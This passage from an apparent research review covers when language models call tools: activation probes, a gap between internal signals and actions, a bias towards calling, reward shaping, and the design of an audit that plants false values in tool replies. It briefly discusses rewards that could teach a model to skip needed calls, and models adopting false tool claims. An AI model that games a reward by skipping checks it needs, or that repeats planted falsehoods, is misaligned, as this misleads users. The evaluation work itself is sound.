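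However, the probes may have been detecting odd names and long numbers rather than gaps in the model's memory, because the hard fact questions are about invented things and the hard sums contain very long numbers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out. They trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At about 0.46 tool calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 82.2% with this probe and 84.8% with the original, so most of the benefit may come from recognising hard-looking tasks.

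The signal was weaker on ordinary factual questions. The When2Tool probe for Qwen3-4B ranked pairs correctly 79% of the time on TriviaQA and 73% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Training new probes on those two sets raised the figures only to 84% and 75%. The activations therefore contain some information about which factual questions the model can answer, but the claim that models "already know" when to call a tool is too strong.

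### Between the signal and the call

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined why a model doesn't call tools more selectively if its activations reflect its need for them. They tested four small open models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Each model tried every question ten times without tools, and the researchers counted a question as needing a tool if the model failed at least once. They then gave the model a calculator or a search tool and recorded whether it called the tool.

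The call rates below, calculated from their counts, are for the TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | Questions that needed a search | Searched when needed | Searched when not needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 215 | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 228 | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 222 | 26% | 17% |

All four models searched more often when they needed to, but they still skipped 57–74% of the needed searches. The definition of need is strict, since a model that answers correctly nine times out of ten still counts as needing to search. TruthfulQA may also raise the skip rate, because a model that has learned a popular misconception is unlikely to treat it as uncertain.

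Cheng and colleagues report a mismatch rate that counts both needed calls the model skipped and calls it made without need. The rate ranged from 30.8% to 41.8% on TruthfulQA and from 26.5% to 54.0% on arithmetic. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest rate on arithmetic, where it used the calculator on 25% of the problems that needed it and 31% of those that didn't. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, mostly erred on arithmetic by making needless calls. It made 1,526 of them and skipped only 140 needed ones.

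The mismatch rate can be misleading because it weights unnecessary searches and missed searches equally. Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate on TruthfulQA was 31.1%. Never searching would have lowered it to 26.3%, but the model would have missed every search it needed.

To find where the errors arose, the researchers trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict whether the model needed a tool and the other to predict whether it would call one. If the signal for need drove the call, the two probes should have relied on similar patterns. The patterns were nearly unrelated in the last layers at the last word of the question, where the model produces the first word of its response. In Llama-3.1-70B, which the researchers added as a check, their similarity was −0.02 on arithmetic and 0.03 on TruthfulQA, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

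Cheng and colleagues then followed each question through both steps. In most of the mismatches, the first probe had correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. In many of these cases, the probe's prediction was close to certain. The researchers call this a knowing-doing gap.

The evidence for this gap is stronger for arithmetic than for facts. A long sum looks difficult, but the wording of a factual question gives little indication of whether the model has memorised the answer. The need probe was also less accurate on TruthfulQA. Most TruthfulQA questions need no search, so even a poor probe would often be right if it usually predicted "no need". Each needless search would then look as if the model had failed to act on what it knew.

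To test how much the probe adds, the researchers also made the models follow its predictions on held-out questions, so any remaining mismatch was the probe's error.

| | Model's own choice | Following the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 15.9% |

On TruthfulQA, never searching would have produced mismatch rates of about 26% and 28%. The probe's rates were lower, so its predictions carried some information about whether a question needed a search, but it was still wrong on one question in five or six.

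### A readable signal may not be a cause

A probe shows that the activations contain information, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could probably read what language a question is in, whether or not the language affects the call. To test for a cause, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the call changes.

Cheng and colleagues tested the signal that predicts calls by pushing activations along its direction on questions where Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had made the wrong choice. This reversed 94.5–100% of the wrong choices on arithmetic and 66–99% on TruthfulQA. They didn't run the same test on the signal for need, and they describe their result for need as correlational. They argue that no output shows whether a model internally represents a tool as needed. But they could still have pushed the activations towards "need" and counted the calls to test whether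 that signal influences the model's choice.

A signal that a probe reads almost perfectly may still be of little practical use. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model that called a tool for 176 of 209 opening messages that needed none. For example, it searched Wikipedia when a user said "hi". One direction in the model's activations ranked prompts that needed a tool above prompts that didn't in 99.8% of pairs. But steering along that direction raised the number of usable replies only from 91 to 93 out of 159, and the developers didn't adopt it. The system already had hand-written rules about when to use tools, which may have left little for steering to improve.

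### A bias towards calling

Some models may call tools too often because they have a built-in bias toward calling them. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents*, studied six open models with 1 to 9 billion weights. When a request needed a tool, the models called one 92–99% of the time. When a request left out necessary details, such as which song to play, the models should have asked the user for the missing information, but they did so only 2–42% of the time.

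The researchers broke the activations down into thousands of simpler components. They picked out those that were more active before a call and those that were more active before a question to the user. Subtracting the average activity of the second group from that of the first gives a margin, m. They then fitted this formula to each model's choices:

p(call) = σ(β × m + β₀)

If the model simply followed the stronger signal, β₀ would be zero, and it would call half the time when the two signals were equal. For Qwen3.5-4B, β was about 4.0 and β₀ about 2.1, so the probability of a call was 89% when the signals were equal (m = 0) and fell to 50% only when the signal for asking was stronger by 0.53. All six models were biased toward calling.

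They tested whether the estimated bias was a cause by steering the models against it. The share of correctly withheld calls rose by 4 to 17 points in five models, and correct calls fell by no more than 5 points in four of those five. In Gemma-3-1B, correct calls fell by 9 points and overall accuracy declined. Gemma-3-4B hardly changed.

It is less clear that m = 0 means the evidence is balanced. The two groups contain different components, so equal average activity doesn't have to mean equally strong evidence for and against a call. The researchers found the bias with nearly all the other margin measures, layers and settings they tried. This makes it less likely that one arbitrary choice produced the result, but the size of the bias still depends on where they put the zero.

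Qwen3.5-4B already had the bias toward calling before instruction training. Letting the finished model reason before it answered raised the share of correctly withheld calls from 36% to 59%. Reasoning seems to have strengthened the signal for asking, but the bias at m = 0 remained.

These results don't show that models prefer tools to memory, because the alternative to calling a tool was asking the user for missing details, and the researchers excluded responses in which the model answered directly. A model can also lean strongly towards answering directly, like the Qwen3-4B model that almost never searched on PopQA.

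### Signals that a name is familiar

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found components in Google's Gemma 2 models that respond to whether the model recognises a subject, such as a film or an athlete. By strengthening these components, they could make a model refuse questions about subjects it knew or invent facts about ones it didn't.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Components that favour declining to answer are active by default, and recognising a name suppresses them. The model therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the components for known answers, the model named a sport for Batkin too.

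A model can recognise a name without remembering a particular fact about the person. When asked for a paper by the well-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. If recognition also suppresses searches, models could skip their tools on obscure facts about famous people, where memory is much less reliable than the person's fame would suggest.

Neither study gave the model a tool, however, so the link to tool calls is only an inference. The closest test is Chen and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-4-E4B, in which removing one component of the model's activations nearly eliminated its tendency to search less for popular subjects. But they found that component by comparing questions on which the model was likely to call a tool with ones on which it was unlikely to, not by looking for a sign that it recognised the name.

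### Training that rewards only correct answers

Developers often train models to use tools with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng and colleagues examined how the choice of reward affects tool calls. They used math problems and a tool that ran Python code, so the results may not apply to search.

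They first measured how often each model solved each problem without the tool, using 1,024 attempts per problem. A model with 922 correct attempts scores 0.90. With this many attempts, they could distinguish a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries from one it never solves.

The number of calls didn't fall consistently as this score rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without the tool. On problems with scores below 0.2, where one would expect the most calls, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made none. Zeng and colleagues think the models wrongly believed they had solved these problems, but some may have been so hard that the models couldn't come up with a useful program to run. Such low-scoring problems were also few. In an earlier test on the same benchmarks, Qwen3-8B scored below one half without tools on only 72 of 1,379 problems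 (1,319 grade-school and 60 competition).

Zeng and colleagues then tracked the number of calls during training. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls per problem. This reward doesn't depend on the number of calls, so training favours any call that raises the chance of a correct answer, even slightly. Some of the extra calls were probably useful, since the trained model solved 40% of the 2024 competition problems, compared with 10% for the original.

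### Training that also rewards fewer calls

The researchers continued training with a second reward, which subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a correct answer. Here is how the two rewards treat the same attempts:

| Attempt | Correctness only | Correctness and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | +1 | +1 |
| Right, 2 calls | +1 | +0.90 |
| Right, 8 calls | +1 | +0.60 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

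The second reward cut the average number of calls from 5.1 to 1.7 for a 7-billion-weight model and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-weight one. These are the results by benchmark, with the number of calls in brackets:

| Model and reward | Grade-school problems | 2024 competition | 2025 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correctness only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, with economy | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
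| 32B, correctness only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, with economy | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Most of the calls therefore did little to improve accuracy. On the 2024 competition, the smaller model gave ten fewer correct answers in 240 attempts, a drop that could be due to chance.

A reward like this could teach a model to skip calls on questions it then gets wrong. A wrong answer always earns less than a right one, however many calls the right one took, but the model has to choose whether to call before its answer is graded. If it would be right 80% of the time after one call, its expected reward for calling is 0.8 × 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.56. Answering from memory earns more if memory is right more than 78% of the time, so the penalty could lower accuracy on such questions by up to two points. If reaching 80% takes ten calls, answering from memory earns more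 as long as memory is right more than 60% of the time. The risk is greatest for questions that take a long search, and it grows if the model overestimates how often its memory is right.

Zeng and colleagues report average accuracy, which can't show whether training makes a model skip tool calls it needs. The average could stay the same if the model lost some correct answers by skipping needed calls and gained as many by avoiding harmful ones. Separating these effects would require counting, before and after training, how often the model skips the call on questions it gets wrong without tools.

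They also tried preference training, which takes two responses to the same problem and makes the model more likely to produce the better one. For example, if both responses are correct but one used six calls and the other none, the training favours the one with none. This cut calls by 83% in one 32-billion-weight model and improved its accuracy on all three benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, calls fell by 23%, while accuracy fell from 43% to 33% on the 2024 competition and rose from 27% to 33% on the 2025 one. With only 30 problems in each competition, neither change in accuracy is reliable. Since the favoured responses are correct ones with few calls, the training examples include skipped calls that worked but none that failed.

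### Teaching models to rely on memory

Other researchers train models on examples of when to call a tool. *SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) used worked solutions that mark which steps need a tool and which the model can do from its own knowledge. The trained models used tools 24% less and performed better overall. But as Cheng and colleagues point out, such work treats the need for a tool as depending only on the question, not on the model. A label that is right for a large model could teach a smaller one to skip searches it needs.

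Basing the labels on the model's own ability avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee fewer calls. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 tasks, with direct answers for those it could solve and tool calls for the rest. The model's calls rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. They also describe 2025 work by Hongshen Xu and colleagues, who trained models to call a tool only when their confidence was low. This roughly halved the calls on arithmetic and factual questions, though the tools in that test always returned the correct answer.

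A training reward can directly discourage a model from skipping searches it needs. *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gave correct answers a larger reward when the model used fewer searches. Wrong answers received a slightly larger reward if the model had searched than if it had relied on memory. Unlike Zeng and colleagues' penalty, this gives the model a reason to search when it is likely to be wrong anyway.

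### Telling the model when to search

Developers can also influence tool calls through instructions. A model can often follow a rule like Anthropic's, which is to search for facts that can change, from the wording of the question. An instruction to search when necessary is harder to follow because the model has to judge its own memory. When Cheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it needed a tool, it answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question, although it had failed 28% of them at least once.

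Stronger instructions can make a model withhold calls it should make. Shi and colleagues added one sentence telling models to ask before acting if a request lacked necessary details. In Ministral-3-8B, this raised the share of correctly withheld calls from 42% to 87% but lowered the share of correct calls from 92% to 36%.

A rule about facts that can change also doesn't cover the obscure river. The instruction allowing searches for obscure facts in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test of Grok would cover it, but the model would still have to identify the river as obscure.

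## Combining the tests in one evaluation

Each of these tests leaves gaps that another can fill, so judging whether a benchmark measures tool use takes several. In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) combined three such tests on 52 research tasks built from the records of real laboratories. In each task, an agent receives the notes and data a laboratory had at one point in its work, and most tasks let it design further experiments. A second AI agent plays the laboratory and returns readings from the real records or from programs fitted to them. A judge agent then compares the first agent's report with what the laboratory later found. Because the records are public, the first agent might already know the answer from training.

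To test this, Wan and Zhu changed the true state of the simulated laboratory in 11 cases, for example by giving a problem a different cause, and kept the agent's starting material word for word the same. In one case, the agent never ran an experiment that touched the change, so the case could not be judged. In eight of the other ten, the agent's conclusion followed the new state. The resulting rate of 80% leaves out the unjudged case, which is like leaving skipped calls out of a follow rate. Counting it as a failure would lower the rate to 73%.

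In closed-book sessions on all 52 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 recalled none of the original conclusions but worked out two of the answers without data. Claude Fable 5.2 recalled one conclusion.

Finally, they tested agents without experiments on 33 tasks whose starting material lacks the decisive data. Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash passed none. With the normal budget, DeepSeek-flash passed six of the same tasks, and at least one of the tested agents passed 28. This control shows that a good score requires experiments, but it is weaker evidence about memory, because a report with the right conclusion can still fail if the agent gathered too little evidence for it. Even an agent that remembered every answer might therefore have passed none. The closed-book sessions make that explanation for the zero scores unlikely.

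### An invented audit of 400 questions

A benchmark of factual questions also needs to compare well-known subjects with little-known ones. For example, an evaluator could give a model 200 questions about each and let it choose whether to search.

| | Common items | Rare items |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the search | 120 | 20 |
| Correct without searching | 114 (95%) | 4 (20%) |
| Searched | 80 | 180 |
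| Correct after searching | 64 (80%) | 144 (80%) |
| Correct overall | 178 (89%) | 148 (74%) |

These are the rates of the invented model that illustrated the score formula, so the whole 15-point gap again comes from the skipped items.

The evaluator then repeats the run with planted values in the tool's replies. The model searches for the same 80 common items and 180 rare ones as before. It repeats the planted value for 60 of the common items and 171 of the rare ones, so its follow rates are 75% and 95%. Out of all 200 items in each group, the answer changed with the tool's reply for 30% of common items and 85.5% of rare ones.

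These shares may be slightly too low, because the model may have rejected some planted values as obviously false but would have accepted true ones. But the tool can't have determined more answers than there were searches, so the true shares are at most 40% and 90%.

A better search engine would also raise the two groups' scores by different amounts. If accuracy after a search rose from 80% to 90%, the common score would rise by 4 points and the rare score by 9. The score on a benchmark made up mostly of common items would therefore barely improve. With nine common items for every rare one, only about 36% of the answers would depend on the tool.

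### How precise the rates are

Another 200 questions would have given slightly different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this creates. If the evaluator drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate p measured on n questions, the usual formula is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the 120 skipped common items, this gives 53.2–66.8%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated benchmarks and found the intervals too narrow for small samples. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails completely at 0% and 100%, where the interval has no width. For small samples they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for z = 1.96 is

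(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

These are the Wilson intervals for the audit:

| | Common items | Rare items |
|---|---|---|
| Skip rate | 60% (53.1–66.5%) | 10% (6.6–14.9%) |
| Accuracy when it skipped | 95% (89.5–97.7%) | 20% (8.1–41.6%) |
| Follow rate | 75% (64.5–83.2%) | 95% (90.8–97.3%) |
| Answers the tool governed | 30% (24.1–36.7%) | 85.5% (80.0–89.7%) |

The intervals for the two skip rates are far apart, so the choice of questions can't explain the difference. The model's accuracy on the rare items it skipped is much less certain because it comes from only 20 answers. The same formula gives 49–94% for TwinLab-Bench's eight out of ten cases, and 0–10% for its zero passes on 33 tasks.

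### Why one run isn't enough

A skip rate of 60% could mean that the model always skips the same 120 items, or that it has a 60% chance of skipping each one. An evaluator can't tell which from a single run. If each skip were a matter of chance, the model's searches in the planted run would cover only about 32 of the 80 common items it searched for originally, plus about 48 others. The evaluator then couldn't combine the two runs item by item. The audit avoids this problem only because the invented model searches for the same items both times.

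Real models are less consistent. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models the same 19 tasks ten times each. Depending on the model, they averaged 1.6 to 3.3 different tool sequences per task. Yagubyan used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in the choice of each word.

Lowering the temperature to 0 removes that randomness in theory, but runs can still differ. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and differences persisted at temperature 0. They calculate that, with typical variation, it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. Results on short tasks can vary much less. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*,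 ran three models ten times on 150 function-calling tasks at temperature 0, and only 0.7–2.7% of the tasks changed between right and wrong across runs.

Runs on different days can differ more than runs on the same day. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 would adopt a false claim from a tool. It did so in 14 of 24 trials on 9 August and in 7 of 24 four days later. The study couldn't identify the cause, and the difference may be due to chance. Search results also change over time. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes sending 100 queries to Google twice, about a week apart. The two sets of results differed more than sets collected at nearly the same time, which also differed noticeably. An evaluator should therefore alternate the kinds of run over the same few days and save the tool's replies.

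Running 200 items five times produces 1,000 answers, but they aren't independent, because the five answers to one item tend to be alike. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this, and *evalci* (2026) reports that they can be more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors. A simpler method is to average the five results for each item and calculate the confidence interval from the 200 averages.

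### The order of work

Each run starts a new conversation, so the model can't carry anything over from earlier runs. The order of the steps matters because later steps depend on what earlier ones found.

1. Choose the items by popularity before seeing any of the model's answers. Otherwise the "rare" group could end up containing whatever the model gets wrong. Page views alone may not be enough, since Pengpun and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy for subjects with sparse Wikidata entries and few Wikipedia editions than page views would suggest.
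2. Match the two groups for difficulty and ease of retrieval. Use the same types of question in both, then run the search tool by itself to check that it finds the answer equally often. After this step, a gap in scores is more likely to reflect the model than the questions or the tool.
3. Run the questions closed-book. This records the model's remembered answers, which the planted values must differ from.
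4. Run the questions with free choice and log every call. This is the only run that measures skipping.
5. Force the tool on every item. Comparing this run with the free-choice run on the skipped items shows what skipping cost or gained. The evaluator has to check that the calls happened. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried to force calls by refusing a model's first answer if it came without one. Qwen3-8B then called a tool 99% of the time, but Phi-4 only 77%.
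6. Plant false values, again with free choice, in every tool that could supply the answer. When the researchers behind *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* also gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable way to check the claim, it used it in all 144 conversations and never adopted the false one.
7. Report every rate separately for common and rare items. Pooled over both groups, the audit's skip rate is 35%, which describes neither.

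### When only the final answers are visible

Some evaluators can't see the tool calls, for example because another company runs the model and shares only its answers. They have to leave out the call log in step 4, so they can't compute the skip rate or the follow rate.

The planted run still works if someone can alter the tool's replies. In the audit, 60 of the 200 common answers would repeat the planted value, so the evaluator could still calculate that 30% came from the tool. The other 140 would still be a mix of 120 skipped searches and 20 answers that didn't follow the reply.

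An evaluator usually can't alter what the search returns in a finished product that has its own web search. If the product lets users switch search off, comparing scores with and without it shows how much search helps. Questions about very recent facts can show whether the product finds answers that its model couldn't have memorised. Neither test shows whether a correct answer about a famous subject came from memory or from search.

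### Errors that would mislead

Counting failed calls as skips inflates the skip rate. If 30 of the 120 skipped common items in the audit were attempts to search that the software couldn't read, the true skip rate would be 45%. Such failures are common in some models and rare in others. In the function-calling tests by Chen and colleagues, malformed output caused 30% of the failures of Llama 3.1 8B but less than 1% of those of Gemini 3.5 Flash. Yagubyan dropped one model because more than 15% of its responses contained malformed calls. An evaluator can avoid this error by reading the model's raw output before the software interprets it. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) does this to separate empty responses, responses without a readable call, and calls with the wrong name or inputs. Responses without a readable call can still include a garbled one, so someone has to read them.

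Differences in prompt wording between groups or runs can create a gap by themselves. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, Qwen2.5-72B called a tool at most 3% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer alone, and at least 61% of the time under the other wordings. Using the answer-only prompt for common items and another for rare ones would produce a gap larger than the audit's 50 points. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that even one verb can matter, since a model often called a tool when asked to "write" a piece of code but could answer directly when asked to "discuss" it.

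Similar averages can also hide such effects. When Chen and colleagues reworded requests without changing their meaning, average accuracy changed by at most about two points, but the models passed different tasks than before. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski warn that two runs with the same call rate may likewise include tool calls on different items. An evaluator therefore has to compare runs item by item.

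Finally, a model whose tool works worse for rare items can look as if it relies on memory. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often different search programs returned a passage containing the answer in their first ten results for PopQA questions.

| Search program | Frequently mentioned subjects | Rarely mentioned subjects |
|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed, which compares meanings | 89.9% | 55.0% |
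| BM25, which matches keywords | 53.8% | 62.6% |

If a model always searched, and answered correctly only when one of the retrieved passages contained the answer, it would score 35 points lower on rare subjects with NV-Embed and 9 points higher with BM25, even though it never used its memory. The retrieval check in step 2 therefore has to use the same search program as the model.
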